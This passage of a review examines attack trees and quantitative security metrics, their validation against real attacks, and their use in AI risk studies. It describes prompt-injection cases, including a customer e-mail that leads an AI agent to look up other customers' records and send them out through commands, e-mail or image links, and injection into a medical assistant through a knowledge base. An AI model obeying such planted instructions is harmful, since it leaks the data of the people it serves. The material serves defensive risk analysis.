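The password path remains the more likely one even if its estimated probability is ten times too high and the other path's is ten times too low. It would take three tenfold errors to reverse the order. Rough leaf estimates are therefore enough for an analyst who only wants to know whether to start with passwords or with guards. If the path probabilities had been 0.15 and 0.1, a twofold error could have reversed the order.

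The same estimates cannot support a claim about absolute probability. Suppose an insurer will cover the company only if fewer than 5% of attempts succeed. The tree gives 15% for the password path. If the first leaf is ten times too high, the true figure is 1.5% and the company qualifies. If employees always give away their passwords, the figure is 50%. For records worth $2 million, the expected loss per attempt is anywhere from $30,000 to $1 million.

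An analyst can find out which leaves deserve more work by changing them one at a time, as Fraile and colleagues recommend. On their skimming branch, lowering each value by 0.1 has these effects:

| Leaf lowered by 0.1 | Likelihood of skimming |
|---|---|
| None | 0.272 |
| Installing the reader, from 0.85 to 0.75 | 0.240 |
| Chip cards stop the attack, from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.306 |
| Contactless use stops the attack, from 0.6 to 0.5 | 0.340 |

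The result depends most on how well contactless use works, so that is the estimate to check first.

### Attacks that are not in the tree

Better leaf values don't help with an attack that has no leaf, like the unnoticed path C in the network example. Suppose the company fixes its password problem and the tree now shows only the break-in, at 0.001. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the analyst reports a range from 0.0001 to 0.01. But the company also sends its backups to a warehouse that isn't in the tree, where a thief would succeed 20% of the time. The true figure is far above the range, because the range covers only errors in the leaves that exist. A missing step in a listed attack is a safer error, because it makes that attack look easier than it is.

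Attack trees give analysts little help in finding attacks they have missed. Oliveira and colleagues point out that the method has no rules for breaking down a goal, so the results are only as good as the analyst's list of attacks. Fraile and colleagues started from an industry classification of cash-machine crime and checked their tree against it for omissions. This check can reveal forgotten attacks but not new ones, because the classification covers only past crimes. The team also wrote out the complete attacks in the tree and found that an early version included attacks that used both explosives and malicious software on the same machine. One branch, in which thieves connect their own device to the machine, contains 900 different attacks.

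Records of whole attacks can sometimes show that a tree is missing a method. If police count 30 skimming cases a year and the leaf values predict five, thieves are probably using a method that is not in the tree. But an analyst who infers the leaf values from the same records, as Buldas and colleagues do, won't see this discrepancy. The program raises the values of the listed methods until they account for all 30 cases, and the company may spend its money on stopping methods that thieves rarely use.

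## Have security measurements ever been shown to predict real attacks?

Validating a model means checking its numbers against outcomes that nobody used to build it. If a program adjusts a tree's leaf values until they account for 30 recorded skimming cases, the tree will reproduce those 30 cases even if it is wrong, so the match doesn't show whether it can predict next year's cases. A few security measurements have passed roughly this kind of validation. The best of them forecasts which of hundreds of thousands of software flaws attackers will exploit. But no published study seems to have compared the probability or cost that an attack tree gives for a system with the results of real attacks on it.

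### How to check a forecast

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops. At the start of the year, it forecasts a 20% chance of a burglary that year for 100 of them and a 2% chance for the other 900. It records these forecasts in advance so that nobody can adjust them afterward. By the end of the year, burglars have broken into 20 shops in the first group and 18 in the second. The insurer's forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast of 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other figure.

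Calibration is not enough, because an insurer that gave every shop a 3.8% chance would also have been calibrated, without knowing which shops were at risk. So the test also needs a comparison with a simple baseline. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a burglary and 0 for none. Lower is better:

| Forecast | Brier score |
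|---|---|
| 20% for 100 shops, 2% for the rest | 0.0336 |
| 3.8% for every shop | 0.0366 |
| No burglaries at all | 0.0380 |

The insurer's forecast separates the two groups well, but it is only 8% better than a forecast that gives every shop the same figure. Predicting no burglaries at all is also correct for 96.2% of the shops, so when the event is rare, a high accuracy rate means little without a baseline.

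Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, argue that checking whether a model's assumptions look reasonable is no substitute for measuring outcomes, even when outcomes are hard to measure. Newton's formula for a falling object, for example, assumes a vacuum. It works for a brick but not for a feather, and we can only find out which objects it suits by measuring.

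They also point out that many security claims cannot be proved false. To refute "a password needs eight characters to be secure", someone would have to show that a shorter password is secure, but nobody can observe that attackers will never guess it. A claim about outcomes, such as "customers who follow this rule lose fewer accounts", can be proved false. In the late 1970s, experts recommended passwords with digits and special characters, expecting people to choose random-looking strings. The experts also recommended storing passwords in scrambled form, which made it hard to check what people chose. Researchers found only about three decades later that the rules did not have the expected effect.

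An attack tree can estimate how often an attack succeeds or how much the cheapest attack costs. A claim that an attack succeeds 35% of the time is testable if somebody can attempt the attack often enough. A claim that the cheapest attack costs $30,000 would be refuted by a cheaper attack, but failing to find one would not confirm it. In *Guarantees in Security*, Marcel Böhme (2024) recommends testing all security claims by looking for a counterexample, repairing both the system and the method that missed it, and starting again. One of his examples is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers had mathematically proved could not leak confidential data. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that secrets could leak through differences in the processor's timing, which the proof did not cover. Böhme's procedure would add missing leaves to an attack tree, but it would not produce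 a success rate.

### A weak hypothesis

Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, reviewed whether anyone had tested security measurements against real attacks. He classified a significant part of the work on measuring security between 1981 and 2008 by its view of security, what it tried to quantify, its assumptions and its type of validation. He found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". Researchers had seldom compared the methods with data or with one another. Many of the methods' assumptions came from other fields and had little empirical support when applied to the security of working systems.

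Verendel called quantified security a weak hypothesis because nobody had tested it properly, not because it had been shown to be false. Shostack replied in a blog post, *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, that the hypothesis was too broad. He compared it to the claim that numbers can correctly represent health, which he would dispute even though many aspects of health can be usefully measured. He suggested narrower claims, for example that measurement can improve the confidentiality of information.

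Commenters on the post mostly sided with Verendel. One had asked researchers why they did not test their models. Some said they had to use a method their colleagues already accepted, and others said they left the testing to somebody else. Another commenter, who had attended the workshop where Verendel presented the paper, predicted that repeating the survey in 2019 would find many more papers but still no firm conclusion.

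*SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (Woods and Rainer Böhme, 2021) reviews empirical studies of harm from cyberattacks. Woods and Böhme think it is more useful to study which security measures work, but such studies are easy to get wrong. Simple statistics can make security look harmful by showing that firms that spend more on it suffer more break-ins.

Firms with strong security can suffer more break-ins than firms with weak security, even when the security works. In a made-up example, 900 of 1,000 banks have strong security, and 10% of those suffer a break-in, compared with 30% of the 100 with weak security. Of 1,000 bakeries, 100 have strong security, and 1% of those suffer a break-in, compared with 3% of the other 900. Strong security cuts the risk by two-thirds in both trades. But if we pool the firms, 9.1% of those with strong security had a break-in and only 5.7% of those with weak security,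 because banks attract more attackers and also buy more protection. Researchers have to account for how attractive and exposed each firm is before they can measure the effect of a defense.

### Two teams and 199 machines

The nearest thing to a test of an attack tree is a test of an attack graph, a similar diagram that a computer generates from a network scan to show how an intruder could use known flaws to move from one machine to the next. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, tested MulVAL, one of the more mature tools of this kind. To their knowledge, nobody had compared such a tool with observed attacks before.

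They used 199 virtual machines in eight fictitious organizations. Scripts based on the records of 17 real computer users sent e-mails, browsed websites and opened every attachment. In November 2012, two teams, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the Swedish armed forces, had 48 hours to break in and find secret keys, using only publicly available tools. They took full control of 40 machines. Sommestad and Sandström compared these with MulVAL's predictions of which machines an outsider could fully control:

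| MulVAL's prediction | Taken over | Not taken over | Share taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 29% |

The teams were more than three times as likely to take over a machine if the program had rated it impossible to take over. The program's predictions were right for 91 of the 199 machines (46%). Predicting that no machine would be taken over would have been right for 80%.

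The 34 machines in the bottom row are clearly errors, but the 74 in the top row may not be, since a team's failure to break in within two days doesn't show that an attack is impossible. The separate program that scanned the machines for flaws had missed every flaw the teams used on the 34. The teams broke into 24 machines through one Windows flaw known since 2008. When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL still found only 13 of the 40 successful attacks, because its rules gave an intruder who broke in over the network limited rights instead of full control. After they corrected that too, it found all 40, but if limited rights counted as a success, it also rated as vulnerable most of the machines the teams had failed to break into. They made these corrections knowing how the attacks had turned out, so the corrections explain the errors but don't validate MulVAL.

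One objection is that the experiment mostly tested the scanner. Sommestad and Sandström reply that researchers had promoted attack graphs as useful because they can run on a scanner's output. They concede that the machines were more vulnerable than a normal company's and that the attackers were not typical, and they call for more tests. The experiment also covers only yes-or-no predictions, so it does not directly test a tree with probabilities on its leaves. But a tree that lacks the leaf an attacker uses would fail in the same way, whatever the probabilities on its other leaves.

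Some researchers compare a model with experts' judgments instead of real attacks. *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment* describes a Turing test of a program that evaluates the security of industrial control systems. In a Turing test, judges try to tell a program's answers from a person's. A program that passes can imitate security experts, but the experts may be wrong. The cash-machine team came closer to testing against attacks when it compared its tree with industry records, but it revised the tree whenever the two disagreed.

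### Students with a license to break in

Another way to get data is to let people attack a real system and record how long they take. Reliability engineers count failures per hour, but a year without a breach doesn't show that a computer is secure if nobody attacked it. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) therefore propose measuring the attacker's effort, which includes skill and money as well as hours, rather than time alone. A system's security is then the probability that a given amount of effort does not breach it.

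Olovsson and colleagues ran an attack experiment on 22 workstations at a Swedish university while other people were using them. They planned to have 10 to 15 attackers, all final-year computer engineering students with ordinary accounts. Nobody planted any weaknesses. The system's administrator carried on as usual, and an experimenter monitored everybody and enforced the rules. The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether such an experiment was feasible. They warned that the rules made the attacks less realistic and that the data depended on how accurately the students reported what they did. They also had no settled way of combining skill, time and money into one number, and chose students of similar ability partly to avoid this problem.

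Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system, then try standard attacks, and finally have to invent new ones. They expected breaches to be much more likely in the standard phase than in the other two. Within that phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as the times to failure of machine parts with a constant failure rate do. If attackers breach a system every five hours on average, the chance of at least one breach within ten hours is

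1 − e^(−10/5) = 0.86.

Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional reliability methods might apply to security. Their study is one of the few cases in which attack data support a formula from reliability engineering. However, they derived the three phases from the same data, so the formula is still a hypothesis, and a fair test would need new attackers. The formula also covers only the standard phase, so its constant rate does not apply to a capable attacker with a new method, who is in the third phase.

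### Scores for software flaws

Published scores are much easier to test, because there are so many flaws to test them on. CVSS, which rates severity, has done badly at predicting attacks. *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson, 2012) tested 18 ways of combining the CVSS scores of a system's flaws into one figure. It compared these figures with the time attackers took in 34 successful attacks during an international exercise with more than 100 participants. CVSS data alone did not accurately predict the time. Figures that used only the most severe flaw did worse than those that used all the flaws.

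That last result fits poorly with the usual assumption in attack trees that the attacker takes the easiest way in. But the most severe flaw is not necessarily the easiest to exploit, and attackers in an exercise may not find it. The study also left out failed attacks, so it can't show whether the scores distinguish systems that are breached from those that withstand attack.

Holm and Rodhe, in *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation*, note that many researchers convert CVSS scores into probabilities for their models. To test how often attacks work, they ran 194 publicly available attack programs against 1,179 virtual machines. They matched each program to a flaw that a scanner had reported on the machine, and simulated a user's clicks where the attack needed them. Only 185 of 5,839 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. An attack on the Windows flaw that had let the Swedish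 teams into 24 machines worked in 40 of 53 attempts. An attack on an older Windows flaw worked in 5 of 232, although the US government's database gives both flaws the maximum rating for impact. A severity score therefore can't stand in for a success probability. A skilled attacker would probably succeed more than 3.2% of the time, because Holm and Rodhe left most of each program's settings at their defaults.

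Holm and Rodhe then trained a model to predict which attacks would work, using facts about the machine, the software and the flaw. It was right on 98.2% of cases held back from training, but a model that always predicted failure would have been right on at least 96.3%. A better measure is the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the successful attacks with few false alarms. The trained model scored 0.73, while one that always predicts failure scores 0. The model did learn something about which attacks work, but its training and test cases came from the same collection of machines.

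EPSS, which estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days, is the strongest example of a security measurement that predicts real attacks. The scores are public, so anyone can save today's and check them against later reports of attacks.

Empirical Security, the company that maintains the model, grades it on how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. A random ranking scores about 0.025 and a perfect one scores 1. *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 4 scored 0.514 on May 4, 2026, and that version 5, which the company planned to release that June, scored 0.633 on the same data. Version 5 covers more than 318,000 published flaws. These are the developer's own figures, but presentation alone can't explain the gap between 0.025 and 0.633.

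EPSS also beats the plausible rule of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher, which selects more than half of all published flaws. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) compares such rules by coverage, the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects, and efficiency, the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. Jacobs counts about 12,000 flaws with evidence of exploitation each month. Even if the CVSS rule selected all of them, its efficiency would be at most about 8%, because it would also select well over 140,000 others.

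Scores can rank flaws well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every EPSS score would leave the ranking and its grade of 0.633 unchanged, but an attack tree that multiplied three of the scores would give a result eight times too low. Empirical Security says version 5 is better calibrated, but its announcement gives no calibration figures. The outcome data also include only detected exploitation, so flaws that attackers exploit without being noticed count as unexploited.

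### From thousands of flaws to one system

If a company's machines contain 200 flaws with an EPSS score of 0.05 each, attackers should exploit about ten of those flaws somewhere in the world this month. The company still doesn't know whether anybody will attack it, whether the attack would work on its machines, or whether its other layers would stop an intruder who got past the first. Calculating a conditional success probability for the whole system requires all of this information, including how often the layers fail together.

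Success rates from a test range are hard to apply to real attacks because they depend on the attacker. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson ran four automatic attack programs for a total of 1,700 hours against the same defenses in the same kind of simulated network. One program, Lore, compromised 97% of the machines on average, another compromised 7%, and a third compromised none.

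Testing a whole system takes many attempts if the defenses are good. Suppose a company's tree gives an attacker a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and testers fail 100 times in a row. If the true chance were 1 in 100, they would still have a 37% chance of failing every time. To rule out anything above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, they would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success. If testers do succeed, the company will fix the hole, so the next attempt will be against a different system. These problems are probably the main reason that a tree's numbers are so much harder to validate than a score for 318,000 flaws, but they don't explain why so few people have tried with weaker defenses, for which a few dozen attempts would be informative.

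### The reactor record

Fault tree estimates are also hard to check because top events are rare. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. US reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, so about 0.2 core melts would be expected at that rate. There has been one, at Three Mile Island in 1979. If the estimate were right, the chance of at least one melt over that period would be about 18%, so the record does not refute it, but a rate several times higher would fit the record better.

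Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which implies one core melt at the study's estimated rate. Five reactors have melted, in three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The comparison is rough because the study examined two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. Three of the five melts were at Fukushima, where one tsunami knocked out the power for several reactors at once. Treating those reactors as independent would have made three melts at one site seem almost impossible.

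The study did better at identifying the main sources of risk. It found that small leaks and human errors contributed more than the large pipe breaks that had worried regulators most. Both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. In 1978, before the accident, an NRC-appointed review group had concluded that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study greatly understated their margins of error.

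Engineers can also use plants' failure records to check whether the leaf values and common-cause fractions in a reactor's fault tree are about right, even if the top event never happens.

In a European project called ASSURANCE, which reported in 2002, seven teams separately analyzed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. Their estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed greatly, although the teams that used probabilities largely agreed on which accidents ranked highest. Because they were estimating accidents rather than attacks, the teams had decades of industrial records to draw on and no opponent who could respond to their results.

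## How have AI risk researchers used, changed or rejected these trees?

AI risk researchers have far fewer incidents to learn from than the teams that assessed the ammonia plant. Some draw attack trees anyway and fill the leaves with ratings designed for software flaws. Others think a tree of a whole system needs more numbers than anyone can supply, so they estimate the success of a few broad attack stages instead. The methods differ mainly in what goes on the leaves and how the gates combine them. The choice of gate largely determines how much a second layer of defense seems to help.

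### Vulnerability scores for a medical assistant

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) analyzes a medical assistant built on a language model. The assistant answers questions from patients and doctors, looks up health records and passes tasks to other programs. The paper has one attack-defense tree for each of three harms: manipulated medical advice, leaked health records and loss of access to the records. One way to manipulate the advice is prompt injection, in which an attacker gets the model to read text and follow it as instructions.

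Most attacks in the trees have two stages joined by an AND gate. The attacker first gains a foothold, for example by stealing a doctor's login, and then carries out the attack itself. To score a leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a published software flaw that resembles the step and reuse its CVSS exploitability score, which measures how easy the flaw is to exploit:

E = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user interaction.

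Each of the last four factors is a fixed number that is smaller when the attack is harder. A simple attack over the internet that needs no login and no action by a user gets 3.89, the maximum. The same attack gets 2.22 if it works only under special conditions. An OR gate takes the highest score among its inputs, and an AND gate takes the lowest because the hardest step limits the attack. The severity of the harm is included only at the top of the tree, to give a score out of 10.

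CVSS scores poorly predict attacks even on the flaws they describe, and the scores used here come from flaws in other products. For example, Nagaraja and Bahsi give the leaf for a malicious user a score of 2.84 because they match it to a flaw that anyone with an ordinary login can exploit.

### A small example

Nagaraja and Bahsi explain their method with a path that has two possible footholds. One scores 2.8 and has low complexity, and the other scores 1.6 and has high complexity. The OR gate takes 2.8. The second stage takes its complexity from the majority of the footholds, on the theory that a difficult way in makes the next step difficult too. One low and one high make a tie, and the rule counts ties as high, which gives the second stage a score of 2.1. The rest of the calculation is

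- path: min(2.8, 2.1) = 2.1
- harm: 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.6
- total: 2.1 + 3.6 = 5.7 out of 10.

They describe counting ties as high complexity as conservative, but it makes the attack look harder and so lowers the risk score. The majority vote can also raise the risk score when the defender removes one of the attacker's options. If the defender removes the harder foothold, which an attacker would be unlikely to use anyway, only the low-complexity foothold remains. The second stage then scores about 3.7, the path scores min(2.8, 3.7) = 2.8, and the total rises to 6.4. Scoring each foothold separately with its own complexity, then taking the higher result, avoids this problem and gives 6.4 both before and after the removal.

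### Why a second layer earns nothing

When an AND gate takes the minimum, only the strongest layer counts. Nagaraja and Bahsi compare sets of defenses against prompt injection and against attacks on the program that hands out the assistant's tasks:

| Defenses | Prompt injection | Attack on task handling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Strengthen the main foothold or footholds | 6.5 | 6.5 |
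| Strengthen every foothold | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Strengthen the second stage only | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Strengthen both stages | 5.3 | 5.3 |

In the last column, strengthening either stage lowers the score to 5.3, and strengthening both lowers it no further, as though one set of defenses did nothing.

If 10% of attackers get past each of two stages, the minimum is 10%, even when the stages fail independently and only 1% get past both. The minimum is correct only when both stages fail on exactly the same attacks, and otherwise it is an upper limit. Taking the hardest step is the right rule for the skill an attack requires, but Nagaraja and Bahsi use their scores to estimate likelihood.

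They regard the rule as an advantage because it stops defenders from paying for redundant protection. Against prompt injection, the most expensive defense is having a person approve every high-impact action, and it adds nothing to the score once the defender has strengthened every foothold. They still suggest human approval as a last resort, for reasons outside the score. If the approver catches attacks that the login protections miss, the score undervalues human approval.

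The tree may also understate the need for human approval because it assumes that indirect prompt injection requires the same footholds as direct injection. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in an outside source such as a medical knowledge base, which does not require a doctor's login. If the tree treated this as a separate route with its original exploitability of 3.89, the total would stay at 7.5 however well the hospital protected its logins. Human approval would then lower the score.

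Without defenses, 13 of the 15 attacks score 7.5, so the method hardly ranks them. Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the trees show where each attack can be stopped, and that changes in the score matter more than its level. However, monitoring and logging never change the score, because they don't make it harder to carry out one successful attack, though Nagaraja and Bahsi agree that both reduce risk.

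### Three ways out of a sandbox

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) uses the same gates with coarser values for the leaves. An analyst rates each step as low, moderate or high, based on whether the attacker has the skill for it and whether it would get past the existing defenses. In the test case, a software developer answers customers' e-mails with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands, browse the web and send messages.

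A malicious customer sends an e-mail with hidden instructions for the agent to look up other customers' records and send them out. The attack needs both a successful injection and a way to get the data out, so the two go under an AND gate. The agent could send the data with a network command, by e-mail, or inside the web address of an image that the developer's chat program loads automatically.

Without extra defenses, the risk is 9, the highest rating. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access blocks only the network command, so the risk stays at 9. If the developer also restricts who can receive e-mails and removes suspicious links from the agent's messages, the risk falls to 3. The injection step stays at "high" throughout, because the agent has to read customers' e-mails to do its job.

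The maximum at the OR gate works well in this case, since closing one exit doesn't stop an attacker who knows about the others. The minimum at the AND gate has the same weakness as before. Once the exits are closed, adding a filter that caught half of the malicious e-mails would not change the result. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact, and advise analysts to look at all the feasible attack steps as well as the easiest path.

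They also rate accidents, such as the agent corrupting the booking records with a faulty database command. The leaf for such a mistake gets its own likelihood but no skill rating, which makes the method a simple kind of attack-fault tree. Giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers this risk from 6 to 3.

### Why SaferAI chose broader steps

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ask how much more damage attackers will do each year with help from AI. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, led the project. The team considered drawing an attack tree for a typical network but decided against it.

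Murray and colleagues conclude that attack trees are at "the wrong level of abstraction" for their purpose. One network cannot represent thousands of different ones, since AI may help attackers more against some than others. Data on particular network setups is also scarce. Experts might also have to supply an impossible number of estimates. For a tree with 30 attack steps as its leaves and five levels of AI ability, each expert would have to give 150 estimates, plus more to account for dependence between any of the 435 pairs of steps.

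They use the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalog instead, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. For each type of attack, they keep only the tactics that the attacker cannot do without. Experts estimate the chance that each tactic succeeds, given that the previous one did, and the product is the attack's conditional success probability. The full calculation is

expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × loss per successful attack.

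The first two factors give the attack frequency, which nuclear security engineers usually leave out. Murray and colleagues need it because AI may increase the number of attacks as well as their success rate.

They put these quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event can depend on other events. Every important quantity in the network can depend on how capable the attackers' AI is. In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) write that "we do not reject trees" and describe their network as containing fragments of fault trees and event trees. But they gave up the detailed tree of a single system.

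### OR and CHOICE

Murray and colleagues use two gates for tactics that split into alternative techniques. With an OR gate, the attacker can try all the techniques in one attack, so the gate's value is the chance that at least one works. With a CHOICE gate, the attacker can try only one. For example, a thief could smuggle data out through disguised network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but trying both would risk exposure.

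Suppose an attacker can get into a company's system with a stolen password, which works with probability 0.2, or by tricking an employee, which works with probability 0.1. The attacker then has to get past a filter that misses 30% of attacks. The company could add a second filter that misses 30% of whatever gets past the first:

| Rule for the two ways in | Rule for the layers | One filter | Two filters |
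|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, as in the medical assistant's trees | Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| OR: the attacker tries both | Product | 0.084 | 0.025 |
| CHOICE: the attacker picks the better one | Product | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| CHOICE: half of attackers pick each | Product | 0.045 | 0.014 |

The choice between OR and CHOICE changes the result by a factor of less than two. Taking the minimum makes the attack look more than twice as likely to succeed with one filter and about eight times as likely with two, because neither filter is stronger than the first layer, so adding them doesn't lower the minimum.

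The companion paper describes the CHOICE gate only in words, so an analyst still has to decide how often attackers pick each option. Estimates based on past habits can be wrong because AI can change those habits. Suppose 80% of attackers use a technique that works 50% of the time and 20% use one that works 30% of the time, for an average success rate of 46%. If AI raises the second technique's success rate to 90%, the same proportions give an average of 58%. But attackers who notice the change will switch to the second technique, and 90% of those who switch will succeed.

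### Nine kinds of attack

Murray and colleagues model nine scenarios. They rate the attackers on a five-level scale from the research organization RAND, from amateurs (level 1) to the best-equipped national cyber units (level 5). They compare a world without useful AI to one where attackers have full access to the best AI of October 2025:

| Level | Attack | Expected loss with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
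| 1 | Phishing e-mails that lead to altered invoices | Rises most |
| 2 | Data theft and extortion with purchased passwords | Rises |
| 2 | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Rises |
| 3 | Flooding a bank's or company's servers with traffic | Rises |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized firm | Rises |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large firm | Falls |
| 4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Rises |
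| 4 | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Rises |
| 5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Falls |

It would be surprising if AI made attackers less dangerous, and the method may explain much of the two decreases. Nearly all the estimates came from language models simulating experts. In these two scenarios, the simulated experts often predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline ranges.

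That second habit can lower the average by itself. For quantities such as the loss per attack, the average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline loss is most likely $2 million but could range from $1 million to $13 million, with an average of $3.7 million. A simulated expert estimates that with AI the most likely loss is $2.5 million and the range is $1 million to $4 million. The most likely loss has gone up, but the average has fallen to $2.5 million.

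Murray and colleagues used two collections of hacking tasks to set the level of AI ability. In Cybench, the AI model has to solve puzzles from hacking competitions, and in BountyBench it has to find real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, and experts then estimated what attackers could do with a model that solved every task up to a given difficulty.

Real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best model on BountyBench, a version of OpenAI's o3, solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the model as if it could solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. On Cybench, the best model the team considered, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 55% of the tasks it was tested on.

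AI models have since surpassed both levels, so the "2025 AI" results describe attackers with outdated tools. Murray and colleagues also modeled an AI that solves every task in both collections, and they estimated significantly higher total risk at that level.

### Nine experts and fifty estimates each

Murray and colleagues also asked human experts for estimates about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each gave 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. Every estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. Experienced forecasters then led an online discussion of the answers, and the experts gave a second round of estimates.

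They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI's assumed ability increased. Some of the disagreement was about how crime works. One view was that AI could not bring in many new ransomware criminals, because the main obstacle is getting a gang to accept you. The LockBit gang, for example, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could manage without a gang by using old, publicly available ransomware code.

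Some experts' ranges were a better guide than others' to whether their guesses might be wrong. An expert whose guess is far from everybody else's should usually be less certain of it, and so give a wider range. Murray and colleagues tested this by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of the guesses from the group's average. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so at least one expert was about as confident when far from the group as when in agreement with it. One expert also gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for a quantity at every level of AI ability.

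Murray and colleagues combine the experts' answers by taking all the values for each calculation from the same expert. Suppose one expert thinks each of two steps succeeds with probability 0.2, and another thinks each succeeds with probability 0.8. Averaging each step first gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Calculating the attack separately for each expert and then averaging gives (0.04 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.34. As before, the product of the averages differs from the average of the products, but here the shared factor is the expert's optimism or pessimism.

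### Comparing people with simulated experts

Other scenarios would have needed thousands more estimates, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario that the human experts had assessed, its probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away. But its quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70%.

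These differences multiply, so if the simulated experts' figures for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the loss per attack were each half the human ones, the total would be one eighth as large. The human experts did predict much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times larger. The simulated experts also varied less than the human ones and sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help attackers less.

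The other eight scenarios rely on simulated experts alone, although a human expert checked for implausible values. Murray and colleagues think these totals may be systematically too low. They present the results as illustrations and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The model also leaves out new defenses developed in response to AI, and it doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, even though better odds should attract more of them. It assumes that attackers can use all of an AI model's abilities. Murray and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards, and they suggest adding the probability of doing so as another factor once safeguards improve.

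### Costs and bands instead of exact probabilities

The companion paper compares this approach with two others. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) estimate the resources an attacker needs for each step of an attack. They call a step a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the total, and they measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for these bottlenecks.

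Suppose an attacker needs 60 hours to find a flaw, 35 to write a program that exploits it and 5 to send the program out. If AI halves the time needed to find the flaw, the attack takes 70 hours instead of 100. If AI makes sending the program instant, the attack takes 95. An AND gate adds the costs of its steps, so each step matters in proportion to its size, unlike under the minimum rule. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they are easier to define and combine across different kinds of risk, whereas costs mix money, time and knowledge, but they consider the two measures complementary.

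Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, take the method used for nuclear plants and apply it to AI. They start with a model's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, and look for possible hazards. They then trace how each hazard could lead to harm, using fault trees and event trees, and consider what could make it spread, such as people deliberately exploiting it. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the likelihood estimate is

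P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misused, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse).

An assessor places the product in a band that covers roughly a factor of ten, rather than reporting it exactly. The assessor then uses a matrix to combine the band with the severity of the harm, which ranges from marginal to globally catastrophic, and get one of ten risk levels.

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0009, which falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the last probability were five times lower, the product would stay in that band. If it were twice as high, the product would be 0.0018, one band up. Bands avoid a false impression of precision, but near a boundary a small change in one estimate can still change the risk level. The formula also has no separate layers, so all of an AI developer's safeguards have to go into the second or third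 probability. A reader cannot tell from the estimate how much each safeguard contributes or whether they tend to fail together.

Murray and colleagues say that searching for hazards this systematically can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The nine scenarios they chose are easier to handle but favor attacks that have happened before, and they acknowledge that their selection may miss entirely new kinds.

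### Checking the estimates

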